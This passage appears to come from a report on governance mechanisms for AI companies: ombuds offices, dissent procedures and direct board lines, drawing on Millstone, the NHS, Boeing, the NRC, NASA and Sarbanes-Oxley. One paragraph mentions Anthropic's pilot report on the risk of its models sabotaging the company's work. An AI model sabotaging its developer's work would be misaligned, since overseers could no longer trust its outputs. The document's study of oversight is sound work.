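Without this rule, an ombudsperson could not promise confidentiality, because the company would count as knowing whatever he heard and its lawyers would want him to pass everything on.

The rule can hurt an employee who does not know about it. Suppose the evaluator speaks only to the ombudsperson, and her manager dismisses her two months later. The company can then say it never knew she had raised a concern, as it can with an anonymous report. After an accident, the executive can also say that nobody warned him. An ombudsperson should therefore explain the rule at the start of the first meeting. Because the launch is ten days away, the evaluator should also send a dated report to a formal channel on the day she speaks to the ombudsperson.

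Companies sometimes describe an ombuds office as if it were a channel for formal notice. If a company's website invites staff to "report safety violations to the ombuds office", an employee could reasonably argue that she gave the company notice by reporting there. The older standards bar ombudspersons from any role the organization has designated for receiving notice, so a company should give an office that takes formal reports a different name.

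Confidentiality can also fail in court, where a judge may want to hear what the evaluator told the ombudsperson. According to the International Ombuds Association, the American Bar Association unanimously urged states in February 2026 to enact a model law on ombuds practice. A model law has no force until a state adopts it, so employees should not assume that an ombudsperson can always refuse to testify.

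### What makes either office independent

An employee in an earlier study asked who pays the ombudsman's salary. Pay is one of several ways an executive can influence either office.

| Feature | An executive can control the office if | He has much less control if |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | He hires its head and can reassign her | The board appoints her for a fixed term and must give written reasons for dismissing her |
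| Budget | His department pays for it | The board sets the budget in advance |
| Reporting line | It reports to him, or to the lawyers advising on the launch | It reports to the board or a board committee |
| Access to records | It has to ask the team under review | An investigator has standing access to the logs, the model and computing time, and an ombudsperson can speak to anyone |
| Power to escalate | Its warnings go through him | It can contact directors on its own judgment, though an ombudsperson first needs the employee's consent to reveal her identity |

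The International Ombuds Association's professional standards only partly settle whom an ombudsperson reports to. The association began reviewing them in 2025 and asked members for comments in early 2026, according to its *Clarifications to the IOA SOPs and Code of Ethics*. Its side-by-side comparison includes two wordings. Under one, the office reports to "the highest authority possible within the organization", and under the other, to the highest level of senior leadership needed to secure its independence. An AI company could meet the second by having its ombudsperson report to the chief executive, which would not help much if the chief executive is pressing for the launch.

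### The Millstone nuclear station

Millstone, a three-reactor power station in Waterford, Connecticut, is the best-known case of a company having to rebuild its concerns program. Its owner in the 1990s, Northeast Utilities, already had an office for employees' concerns, the Nuclear Safety Concerns Program. George Galatis, an engineer, had objected since 1992 to the way Unit 1 moved hot fuel into a storage pool during refueling, which he believed the unit's license did not allow. Time magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996. By the end of that month, all three reactors were shut down.

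A file from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, describes one such dispute. An employee, whose name the NRC removed, wrote to a manager that he was dissatisfied with the company's answers and might take "definitive action, possibly with the NRC". A task force took up his issues, but he later wrote that it was not addressing them. He then went to the company's concerns program and to the NRC. A Connecticut state nuclear advisory council criticized the company's "ineffective and arrogant approach to management" of its plants and faulted both the company and the NRC for failing to respond promptly to employees' concerns.

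The regulator issued two orders that year. In August, the NRC (1996) required an independent assessment of the company's work to correct design and management deficiencies at the plant. In October, a separate NRC (1996) review concluded that problems with employee concerns persisted mainly because of the work environment and management failures. The second order was issued the same day. According to the NRC (1998), it barred the company from restarting any unit until it had submitted a comprehensive plan for reviewing and resolving employees' safety issues and ensuring that people could raise them without fear of retaliation.

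The company also had to pay an outside organization to oversee the plan. The order set conditions that an executive would find hard to get around:

- The overseer could have had no direct previous involvement with Millstone.
- The NRC had to approve its staff's technical qualifications and its oversight plan.
- It had to send its findings to the company and the NRC in parallel, so managers could not soften them first.

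The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants, and the NRC accepted the firm. From May 1997, the firm, the company and NRC staff held about a dozen meetings on the work. In a January 1999 briefing, the NRC said the meetings were open to the public and held near the site.

The overseer's tasks also indicate how the NRC meant to judge recovery. They included auditing how the company had reviewed employees' concerns, monitoring corrective actions, auditing investigations of discrimination complaints and surveying the workforce. A company could do well on a survey and badly on an audit, or the reverse, because a survey can show that employees feel free to speak, while an audit of closed cases shows whether the company dealt properly with what they said.

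Unit 3 restarted in July 1998. The following January, Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, gave the commissioners the staff's assessment and recommended ending the order. One commissioner, in a vote published by the NRC (1999), agreed because the company had maintained a good environment for raising concerns and an effective program for seven months, with little involvement from Little Harbor. He also considered the company's plans for monitoring the environment adequate. However, he supported its plan to keep Little Harbor on for a time because of recent issues raised by the NRC's inspector general, a new management structure and the coming restart of Unit 2. Unit 2 restarted in May 1999, but Unit 1 never restarted.

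### Whether the program or the shutdown changed Millstone

Millstone had a concerns program before the shutdown, so having one cannot by itself explain the recovery. The company then overhauled the program, and at the same time an outsider started checking it and the reactors earned nothing until the NRC was satisfied. In a report on its work in 1997, the state council, NEAC, called the programs for employee concerns and the work environment essential to the restart effort. The company therefore had a large financial reason to fix them, whatever its managers thought of the people who complained.

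The most useful evidence that the change was more than an effort to satisfy the regulator comes from the seven months after Unit 3 restarted, when the company had one reactor running again and the consultants were doing less. But the order was still in force and Unit 2 was still shut, so much of the pressure remained. A fairer test would have been the company's behavior several years later, with every order lifted and a costly outage at stake.

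The NRC's power to keep the plant shut was probably the main reason managers acted. The rebuilt program gave employees a place to raise concerns, and the parallel reports let the NRC check whether it worked. Without the threat of a longer shutdown, Northeast Utilities could have set up a better office and neglected it as it had neglected the first.

An AI company that adopts a concerns program voluntarily does not face the pressure that Millstone did. Its board could create some by refusing to approve a release until an outside reviewer confirms that every serious safety concern has been properly investigated. The reviewer could also follow Millstone's arrangement more closely by sending the same report to directors and executives at the same time. This would work only if directors were willing to miss a launch date.

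### England's Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has the largest system of this kind. In 2015, Robert Francis, a lawyer who had led an inquiry into poor care and needless deaths at a hospital in Stafford, recommended that every NHS organization appoint someone staff could take concerns to, a role that became the Freedom to Speak Up Guardian. Guardians listen in confidence, help get a timely response from the organization and make sure the worker hears it. Like ombudspersons, they do not run the investigation themselves, but they press more actively for an answer.

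More than 1,500 guardians now work in NHS organizations, private providers, hospices and national bodies, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026). The number of cases they received rose from 7,087 in 2017/18 to 38,158 in 2024/25. In the first half of 2025/26, they received 18,113, almost the same as a year earlier. Only 12.2 percent of those cases were anonymous, a much smaller share than on company hotlines, which suggests that many people will give their names to a person they can meet.

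Patient safety or quality came up in 17.0 percent of the cases, and inappropriate attitudes and behavior in 41.6 percent. A similar office at an AI company would probably spend most of its time on how colleagues treat each other, so it would need a way to spot the rare urgent technical concern.

Workers reported suffering for speaking up in 475 of the 18,113 cases, or 2.6 percent. This rate would be encouraging if it captured all such cases, but a guardian may never hear that a worker was passed over for promotion a year later. Of the 5,304 workers who gave feedback, 74.1 percent said they would speak up again, but there were fewer than three responses for every ten cases, and people who had a bad experience may not have replied.

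The annual survey of NHS staff includes people who never went to a guardian. In 2025, its score for speaking up fell to 6.37 out of 10, the lowest in five years.

| Type of concern | Staff who felt safe raising it | Staff who believed the organization would act |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe clinical practice | 71.1% | 55.5% |
| Any concern | 61.5% | 47.6% |

Guardians may still have helped, since confidence might have fallen further without them. But while the number of cases multiplied, nearly half of the staff still doubted that their employer would act even on a clinical safety concern. This fits the earlier finding that employees stay silent because they think speaking up is futile, as well as out of fear. Guardians can reduce fear by listening, but only managers and boards can act on the concerns.

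In a review that the National Guardian's Office published in March 2026, 60.4 percent of temporary workers felt they had no voice in the NHS, and many feared losing future shifts. Contractors who test an AI company's models are likely to have the same worry, because the company can decline to hire them again.

The National Guardian's Office trained guardians, advised them in confidence, kept a public register and reviewed organizations where speaking up seemed to be going wrong. In July 2025, Penny Dash, in a review of patient safety bodies, recommended handing its responsibilities to health care providers and NHS England, the body that runs the service nationally. The office closed on June 30, 2026. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* sets out what happened to its work:

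- NHS England supports guardians' networks, provides their basic training and collects data from the main NHS bodies.
- Employers alone are responsible for making sure their guardians have training, and must publish their names and contact details.
- The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health care providers, checks guardian arrangements when it inspects NHS trusts.
- The public register and the separate reviews of speaking up have ended, and national data collection from family doctors' practices and private providers has paused for 2026/27.

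*Freedom to Speak Up Guardian role will remain part of NHS Standard* (National Guardian's Office, 2025) reports that the guardian role will stay in the standard NHS contract for 2026/27. *Nine out of ten guardians would recommend role to others* (National Guardian's Office, 2025) reports a survey finding that guardians liked the role but needed better support.

The online petition *Protect Patient Safety and closure of the National Guardians Office* opposed the closure on the grounds that the office safeguarded guardians' independence. The argument has merit, because a guardian in dispute with her own chief executive could previously ask a separate national body for advice. In the consultation, some people feared that guardians would hesitate to approach NHS England, which is also a regulator, while others welcomed its greater authority. Many respondents also felt that the old office's reviews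 had not yet had their intended impact. It is too early to tell whether inspections can replace the office.

### Boeing's ombudsperson

Some employees of the aircraft maker Boeing have a conflict of interest built into their jobs. Under an arrangement called an Organization Designation Authorization, the aviation regulator, the FAA, lets more than 1,000 people at Boeing approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the agency's behalf. Boeing, which calls them unit members, pays most of them and decides on their promotion. An AI evaluator is in a similar position if the public relies on her tests and the executive in charge of the launch influences her pay.

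Shareholders sued Boeing's directors over their safety oversight after two 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. Levin reported in *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* that 35 percent of Boeing employees in a 2021 FAA survey raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence. In June 2022, the company appointed Mark Fava, an aviation lawyer, as ombudsperson for unit members, according to Ombuds Blog's *Boeing Touts Ombuds in Latest Safety Report* (2024).

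Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2022* (2022) described the company's ombudsperson as a neutral third party who would report to the chief aerospace safety officer, an executive. By the time of the *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025), the office was also reporting to a board safety committee twice a year. These reports can show directors recurring problems, but they would probably come too late for a dispute over an aircraft due for delivery within days.

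Congress had meanwhile required an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture. Its members, who came from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines, other manufacturers and universities, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* presented their findings in February 2024. The panel agreed that Boeing's move of unit members into a separate reporting structure had left fewer opportunities for retaliation, but found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings. Some unit members described changes in their leaders' behavior, or new assignments they had not asked for, after concerns about interference.

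The new structure was also only partly put into practice, because some engineers rarely dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's yearly audit of engineers' work for the FAA also involved the company supervisors who controlled the engineers' pay and careers.

The FAA panel found similar problems with reporting in the wider company. Boeing had an online channel called Speak Up, but employees distrusted its anonymity, did not know which reporting system to use and preferred to tell their managers. Those managers did not consistently enter the concerns in the company's safety system. A manager could also end up investigating a report from his own reporting chain. Boeing often failed to tell people what happened to their reports. It gave the panel none of the figures it requested on whether the measures for unit members were working.

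The FAA announced in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it had accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. Boeing then stopped assigning Speak Up reports to the sender's direct manager and let senders follow their cases online. It received 220 percent more reports in 2024 than in 2023. Some of that rise must have come from the attention after a fuselage panel blew out of a 737 Max in flight in January 2024. Boeing's *2024 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024) described an increase of more than 500 percent in the first two months of that year, before most of the changes.

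An outside firm has also surveyed unit members for Boeing, under FAA oversight. The share who had perceived interference in the previous 12 months fell from 13.9 percent in 2022 to 12.1 percent in 2023 and 8.9 percent in 2024. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reported 40.1 percent for 2019 but cautioned against comparing that survey directly with the 2022 one. Boeing says the improvement from 2022 to 2025 was statistically significant.

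The trend is good, but it does not show how much the ombudsperson contributed, because Boeing also changed reporting lines and training in the same period. About a third of those surveyed did not answer, and employees under pressure may be the least willing to. Even at 8.9 percent, more than 50 respondents had perceived interference within a year. AI companies could usefully copy the survey. An outside firm could ask evaluators each year whether anyone had pressed them to shorten a test or soften a result, and send the answers to the board.

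In one case of interference that became public, a Boeing employee pressed a unit member to sign off on a 737 Max so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the unit member had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. This was one of the violations for which the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million in September 2025. The violations occurred between September 2023 and February 2024, more than a year after Boeing appointed the ombudsperson. BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026) reports that Boeing paid in January 2026 and quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal, who called such fines "easily absorbed as the cost of doing business".

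It is unclear whether the unit member ever contacted the ombudsperson. Even if he did, his protection came from Boeing's need for a signature from someone acting for the FAA. In the ten-day release case, the release does not require the evaluator's signature, so an ombudsperson could help her only by persuading someone else to act.

Boeing still had the ombudsperson in 2026, according to its sustainability report for that year (Boeing, 2026). The FAA has returned the company's full authority to certify that its aircraft are safe to fly. In November 2026, the Transportation Department's inspector general began auditing how well the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026).

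### Ombudspersons at AI companies

There is no well-known example of an ombudsperson with these features at a company building the most capable AI models, but a company can run such an office without announcing it. An employee or director who wants to find out can ask for the office's charter, which should state who can dismiss the ombudsperson, whether he can go to the board, and whether speaking to him counts as notice to the company.

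A small AI company could hire an outside ombudsperson part-time, as some health care organizations buy guardian services from commercial providers. A concerns program is harder to outsource, because few outsiders can both judge model evaluations and handle the test material safely. The company could train a few evaluators from unrelated teams in advance and let the board's appointee call on them when someone raises a concern. They would need protected time for this work, because otherwise an executive could keep them busy until after the launch.

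## Dissent procedures that require a written answer

Some concerns involve no misconduct and no need for secrecy. The evaluator and the colleague who stopped the test may agree that the team ran 70 of 200 tasks and disagree only about whether 70 were enough. If she is willing to put her name to her objection, she could use a dissent procedure, which formally requires an organization to review a technical disagreement and answer it in writing. The NRC, which kept Millstone shut, has run such procedures for its own staff since at least the 1980s. NASA adopted one after it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

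### The NRC's Differing Professional Opinion program

Suppose an NRC engineer believes that the agency has accepted a faulty analysis of a reactor's cooling system. She should first talk to her managers. If that fails, and the agency has settled its position in a signed document, she can file a Differing Professional Opinion. The NRC (2023) set out the steps in a management directive, though it has since revised the program to make it faster.

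On the form, the engineer identifies the position she disputes, explains why she disagrees and what could happen if the agency ignores her, and proposes an alternative. She rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity, and can suggest people for the review panel. If she wants to keep her name from the reviewers, a manager can file the form for her and relay messages. The program does not cover fully anonymous opinions or allegations of misconduct, which go to other offices.

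A program manager checks that the form qualifies and may bring the engineer and the decision-maker together to settle the matter informally. If they cannot agree, a panel reviews the dispute. The panel normally has three members, including one from the engineer's list. Its chair normally comes from outside the office that will decide the case and cannot be the engineer's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. As far as possible, panel members should not have helped form the disputed position.

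The panel first agrees with the engineer on a short summary of the issues, which makes it harder to answer a question she didn't ask. It then reads records and interviews people, and it can consult outside experts. It should not consider her qualifications or possible motives. The panel sends its report to the decision-maker, who need not follow it but must give the engineer a written decision that an independent reader could understand.

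| Step | Target in business days |
|---|---|
| Screening | 10 |
| Attempt at informal resolution | 10 |
| Appointment of the panel | 10 |
| Panel's report | 75 |
| Written decision | 30 |
| Total | 135 |

The total is a little over six months. The engineer then has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's top staff official, or to the commissioners if the office concerned reports to them. The agency aims to decide an appeal within another 77 business days. Contractors can file an opinion but cannot appeal. When the case closes, the engineer can ask the agency to publish the file, with or without her name, but the decision-maker has the final say on what to release.

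The main weakness is that the decision-maker normally heads the office that issued the disputed document. In the ten-day release case, the decision-maker would be the executive. Choosing one panel member from the evaluator's list would make a one-sided report less likely, but the executive could still reject the report.

Filing an opinion also leaves the disputed position in force. If the issue seems to pose an immediate danger, the program manager alerts senior managers, who can act at once, but nothing stops automatically. Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed an opinion in July 2013 arguing that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that important equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his opinion and, in September 2014, his appeal. It let the plant operate in the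 meantime.

### Objecting before anyone signs

NRC staff can also object earlier. Many agency documents circulate for concurrence, meaning each employee on a list signs to show agreement. Under NRC rules (2020), an employee who wrote, contributed to or reviewed a draft can refuse to concur and explain why on a form.

The employee's supervisor adds comments. The senior manager above the person who will sign the document then oversees the review and appoints a coordinator to work through the issues. The employee gets a written evaluation if she asks. Her objection also goes to everyone else on the list, and people who have already agreed can withdraw their agreement. This is valuable because some may have signed without knowing about the problem.

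The signer normally has to wait until the review is complete. In rare circumstances he can sign earlier, but he must first coordinate with the director of the Office of Enforcement. Under the previous rules, he only needed a "compelling reason" to sign early. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, recommended the extra check.

Non-concurrence has no fixed deadline. The review should fit the document's normal schedule if possible, but signers should allow more time if they need it, and managers should not blame the objector for any delay. Managers also may not remove an employee from the concurrence list to stop her from objecting.

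Non-concurrence would suit the evaluator much better than a six-month review, because the launch summary is a draft that still needs approval. But she could use non-concurrence only if the company required evaluators, and not just the executive, to agree to the summary.

### How dissenters at the NRC have fared

The NRC (2014) counted 28 Differing Professional Opinions submitted since 2004 and 24 decisions. It did not report how often a decision changed the agency's position, which a potential dissenter would most want to know. The agency also surveyed the 12 submitters who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said managers had heard their views, eight found the panel independent and timely, and seven thought the process had added value to the final decision. Six had received an award. These results are good, but the survey excluded anyone who had resigned over how managers treated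 them.

Staff as a whole were less confident. Only 15 percent said they would be unwilling to use the program, but 18 percent worried that it could harm their careers and another 46 percent were unsure.

People who had used the non-concurrence process gave a much worse account of it. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported on an agency survey in which three-quarters said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting. Sixty-three percent felt excluded from work activities, 25 percent thought they had missed promotions and 25 percent reported verbal abuse. These four figures would fit a group of eight people (six, five, two and two), so they may describe very few employees. Only 32 percent said that managers had fully considered their views before the decision.

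A 2018 NRC study of reprisals caused more alarm. According to Utility Dive, every response to a 2016 survey of people who had filed Differing Professional Opinions described exclusion from work and lost advancement. Only two or three people filed an opinion in a typical year, so the survey probably had only a handful of responses. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* treated the responses as evidence of a wider problem. The NRC replied that it strongly believed in an environment where people could raise concerns without fear. Congress later required the NRC to report on how it was carrying out the study's recommendations.

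These surveys are too small to show how often managers retaliate, but employees have long feared retaliation. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, an audit from 2000, noted that earlier reviews of the program had also found this fear. The agency has forbidden reprisals and given awards to dissenters, but some employees still expect to suffer for using the program.

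### The requests for images of Columbia

About 82 seconds after Columbia launched on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done. They wanted the US military to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced three separate requests for images. The head of the group that reviewed launch film asked a shuttle manager. A manager at a contractor, United Space Alliance, asked the NASA official in charge of integrating the shuttle's systems. Rodney Rocha, an engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, e-mailed his own engineering manager. NASA officials approached the Defense Department, but Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, stopped the request on January 22. She had asked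 other managers, but not the team assessing the damage, whether anyone had a formal requirement for the images.

Rocha then wrote an e-mail calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to senior managers, because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads. Two days later, his team presented an analysis that was very uncertain because they had no images, and the mission's managers concluded that the foam did not endanger the crew. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

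The board concluded that NASA's organizational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. Engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but here they had to prove that it was unsafe before managers would request images, and they needed the images to prove it. The evaluator is in much the same position if the executive asks her to prove that the model is dangerous, since the 130 missing tasks might have proved it.

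A duty to answer Rocha's team in writing might have helped, because whoever wrote the answer would have had to find out who wanted the images and why. The answer would have had to come within days. According to NASA's analysis for the board, the shuttle Atlantis might have been able to rescue the crew, but only if managers had discovered the damage early in the flight.

### NASA's technical authority and formal dissents

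The board recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA now has three lines of technical authority, for engineering, safety and health. Their members work alongside a program's staff but report outside the program. A program manager needs their agreement to depart from a requirement they control.

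NASA also lets individuals dissent from a team's decision. A member can agree, disagree but support the decision, or disagree and file a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons. They take it to the next level of management in both the program and the technical authority, and the dissenter can continue up to NASA's administrator. The joint document would be useful in the ten-day case because its first line would give the agreed fact that the team ran 70 of 200 tasks, which is much of what an investigator would otherwise have to find out.

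If possible, managers should resolve a dissent before they act. A program manager may go ahead "at risk" while the dispute continues, but must inform the level above.

The system had a serious test before the shuttle Discovery's flight in July 2006. NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both recorded objections to launching, because more foam might come off the tank. Unlike Rocha's e-mail, their objections reached the person with the authority to decide, Administrator Michael Griffin, who launched anyway. The two officials did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter at the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, but that does not show who had judged the risk better.

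NASA's experience with Boeing's Starliner capsule is more mixed. Thrusters failed as it carried two astronauts to the space station in June 2024. Boeing argued that Starliner could bring them home safely, but NASA decided in August to return it empty. Administrator Bill Nelson linked the decision to lessons from the two lost shuttles. In February 2026, NASA published an investigation that criticized its own leadership and decision-making as well as Boeing's engineering. Arguments over how to bring the crew home had become unprofessional, so formal rights to dissent had not made disagreement easy.

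There is little systematic evidence beyond such cases. When the NRC compared its procedures with those of other organizations, Harrison reported that NASA's only performance measures were questions in its safety culture surveys.

### Whether a dissent should pause the decision

The three procedures give different answers on the main design choices.

| | Differing Professional Opinion | NRC non-concurrence | NASA formal dissent |
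|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the decision | None, unless managers choose to act | Waits for the review, with rare exceptions | Waits if possible, but the manager can proceed at risk |
| Reviewer | A panel, normally with one member from the submitter's list | A coordinator chosen by the manager above the signer | The next level of program and technical managers |
| Final decision | Head of the office that took the position, then an appeal | The manager above the signer reviews the dissent, and the signer issues the document | The next level up, and ultimately the administrator |
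| Publication | If the submitter asks and the decision-maker agrees | If the employee asks and management agrees | Mainly internal records |

The case for pausing a launch is that the company may be unable to undo it. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights people have downloaded, and even a withdrawn model may already have done harm. But a right to stop any launch would give each employee considerable power over the company's schedule, and an executive might respond by keeping likely objectors away from launch documents.

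A short automatic pause would avoid most of both problems. The evaluator might file her dissent on the first day, and a reviewer could compare the plan with the logs on the second. By the fourth day, someone who does not own the deadline would decide in writing whether to run the remaining tasks or launch without them. The pause would not delay the launch if the company settled the issue before the planned date. If the executive could override the pause, he should have to sign a written statement of his reasons, and the company could send an unresolved dispute to the board.

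The company also has to decide who has the burden of proof. It could not launch anything if it had to disprove every fear, so the evaluator should first have to identify a specific gap and explain why it matters. Whoever wants to launch should then have to show that the gap is acceptable. Shifting the burden this way is easy to justify in her case because the company had promised the full test. Without that promise, she would need a better argument for why 70 tasks were too few.

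A company would need to adjust the NRC's method of choosing reviewers. It could agree in advance on a list of people who are competent and have permission to see dangerous test material. The evaluator would pick one reviewer from the list and the launch team another. At a small company, the list might contain only two or three people, all of whom know the executive, so it might have to include outsiders.

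Publishing decisions on past dissents helps future dissenters judge whether the procedure is worth using. The NRC said in 2014 that it was the only agency with this kind of process to publish summaries of its decisions. Harrison noted that the Food and Drug Administration's staff survey results improved after it made dissents much more visible. An AI company could show employees every closed case with the dangerous details removed, and publish how many dissents it received and how many changed a decision.

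People outside an organization can also use its written records. In a September 2026 letter, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked the NRC for every dissent about its current overhaul of nuclear regulation, including non-concurrences and Differing Professional Opinions, along with management's responses (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). A company's lawyers may worry about creating such records because a court could later demand them, but that risk also gives managers a reason to answer carefully.

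### Delay and ritual

Managers often object that dissent procedures are slow. Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the NRC's two dissent processes. Managers who decided cases mostly complained about efficiency, while employees who filed them mostly complained about effectiveness. The agency's tracking data confirmed that the processes took too long.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), based on a workshop and meetings with former commissioners, managers and staff, recommended faster reviews, with effort proportional to an issue's safety significance. The NRC revised both dissent processes in March 2026 to cut the time each dissent takes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Mike King, the NRC's operations chief, told Nuclear News that debating disagreements openly leads to "a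 better, more defensible, more technically rigorous decision".

The complaint is fair about individual cases but weaker about the organization as a whole. The NRC makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a year and had been receiving only two or three Differing Professional Opinions. Reviewing them took staff time but did not delay the decisions, because the disputed positions stayed in force. Non-concurrence can delay a document, but it also reveals the disagreement while changes are still easy to make.

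A company can save time without turning people away. Senior NRC managers told Harrison that they wanted to keep access to both processes open and then adjust the effort spent on each case. A single reviewer could handle a simple issue, and a repeated complaint with no new information could get a brief answer.

The criticism that dissent becomes a ritual is harder to answer. Harrison found wide agreement at the NRC that the agency would keep both processes even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal response. That reason is respectable, since employees who lose an argument may accept the result more easily if someone explains it. But a company could use the same reasoning to defend a procedure that only produces polite refusals.

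Requiring a written answer does not guarantee that anyone has thought about the objection. In a paper proposing changes to reactor inspections, NRC staff informed the commissioners of a non-concurrence about how inspectors screen out minor findings. The NRC has since announced changes to how it evaluates such findings. The objection apparently reached the people in charge and did not stop the change, but the same thing would have happened if they had considered it carefully and disagreed.

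A low success rate of dissents proves little, since most dissenters may be wrong. Counting dissents doesn't help much either because, as Harrison pointed out, the number can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. An outside expert could provide a better check by rereading a sample of rejected dissents a year later, when more is known about each model, and judging whether the written answers dealt with the actual objections. A company could also borrow a rule from the Food and Drug Administration, where a decision-maker who goes against a recommendation has to write a memo explaining why.

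### The nearest equivalent at an AI company

No leading AI company appears to have published a procedure that lets any employee file a technical dissent, influence the choice of reviewers and receive a written decision before a release. The nearest public example is Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work. Anthropic published it with two written reviews, one from an internal team assigned to challenge such assessments and one from METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. Both reviewers broadly accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but criticized parts of the argument.

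This goes further than the NRC in one respect, because an outside organization reviewed the reasoning and the public could read that organization's criticisms. But Anthropic chose the subject and the reviewers. An evaluator on another team could not have used the process to challenge a shortened biological-weapons test, and nobody would have had to answer her. Anthropic also published the report months after releasing the model it mainly covered, so the reviews could not have delayed that release.

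## Direct lines to the board

A board-direct line delivers concerns to directors without passing through executives. Directors have to make the final decision on a dissent because they are the only people above the chief executive, but they depend on the chief executive for most of their information. Without such a line, directors in the ten-day release case would probably see the same summary presented at the launch meeting.

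Any employee can write to a director, but she may not know which one to choose. A director with no procedure for such letters may forward hers to the chief executive and ask what it is about.

### From the evaluator to a director

The company first has to tell its staff whom to contact. It could name an independent director, someone who neither works for the company nor depends on its managers for income, and a substitute for concerns that involve that director. Both would normally sit on a board committee responsible for safety.

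Directors have other jobs and don't monitor an inbox, so someone has to receive reports for them. The general counsel would often have a conflict of interest, so the committee could instead hire an outside law firm and a technical adviser, and pay them from a budget the board sets in advance.

Suppose the evaluator writes to the committee's lawyer on the first day. She describes the missing tasks but attaches no dangerous test material. The lawyer records the report, sends her a dated receipt and calls the named director that afternoon. By the third day, the technical adviser has compared the test plan with the logs. On the fifth, the committee meets by video and hears from the executive and from the colleague who stopped the test. It then decides whether the launch can go ahead, records its reasons and sends the evaluator a written answer.

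The committee should also meet each evaluator without executives present on a fixed schedule, such as every quarter and before each major release. If these meetings happen only on request, executives will want to know who asked. The calendar won't show who has a concern if everyone on the testing team has a meeting.

A direct line to the board would probably not overwhelm directors with complaints, judging by ordinary company hotlines. At the rates NAVEX found among its customers in 2025, a company with 5,000 employees would receive about 82 reports a year, with fewer than one about product quality and safety. An AI company would surely get more safety reports than that, but a lawyer could send the complaints about expenses and rude managers elsewhere.

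### The accounting model

US law already requires a line to the board for one subject, accounting. In August 2001, Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, warned its chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company's accounting might ruin it. Lay, himself an executive, chose who would investigate, and he picked a law firm that had worked on some of the deals she was questioning. The firm saw no need for a wider investigation, and Enron went bankrupt that December.

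Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 301 requires the audit committee, the group of directors that oversees a company's accounts, to set up procedures for "the receipt, retention, and treatment of complaints" about accounting and auditing (Journal of Accountancy, 2010). Employees must be able to submit concerns confidentially and anonymously. Every committee member must be independent and may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company. The committee can hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher, stock exchanges may not list the shares of a company that does not comply.

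The law is much vaguer about how the committee must handle complaints. Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) pointed out that neither the Act nor its rules told the committee what to do with one. A committee could therefore formally comply by collecting reports, handing them to managers and reading a summary every quarter.

It is also unclear whether the people who know most use these lines. Lipman, in *Improving the Flow of Information to the Audit Committee*, argues that hotlines have mostly not led managers to bypass the chief executive or finance chief, and cites a 2011 survey in which only 6 percent of employees would use one. Detert and Edmondson found that people consider it disloyal to expose a boss to his superiors, which would help explain this reluctance.

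A safety committee could copy much of section 301, but would have to fill these gaps.

| | Section 301, for accounting | What a safety equivalent would need |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing | Serious risks from a model, including those that break no law |
| Recipient | Independent audit committee | Independent safety committee |
| Outside help | Lawyers and other advisers | Also evaluators with permission to see dangerous test material |
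| Deadline | None | A first decision within days, and before the launch |
| Answer to the employee | None required | A written answer, which the committee keeps on file |
| If the company does not comply | It can lose its stock market listing | No release until the committee confirms that it has dealt with every serious concern |

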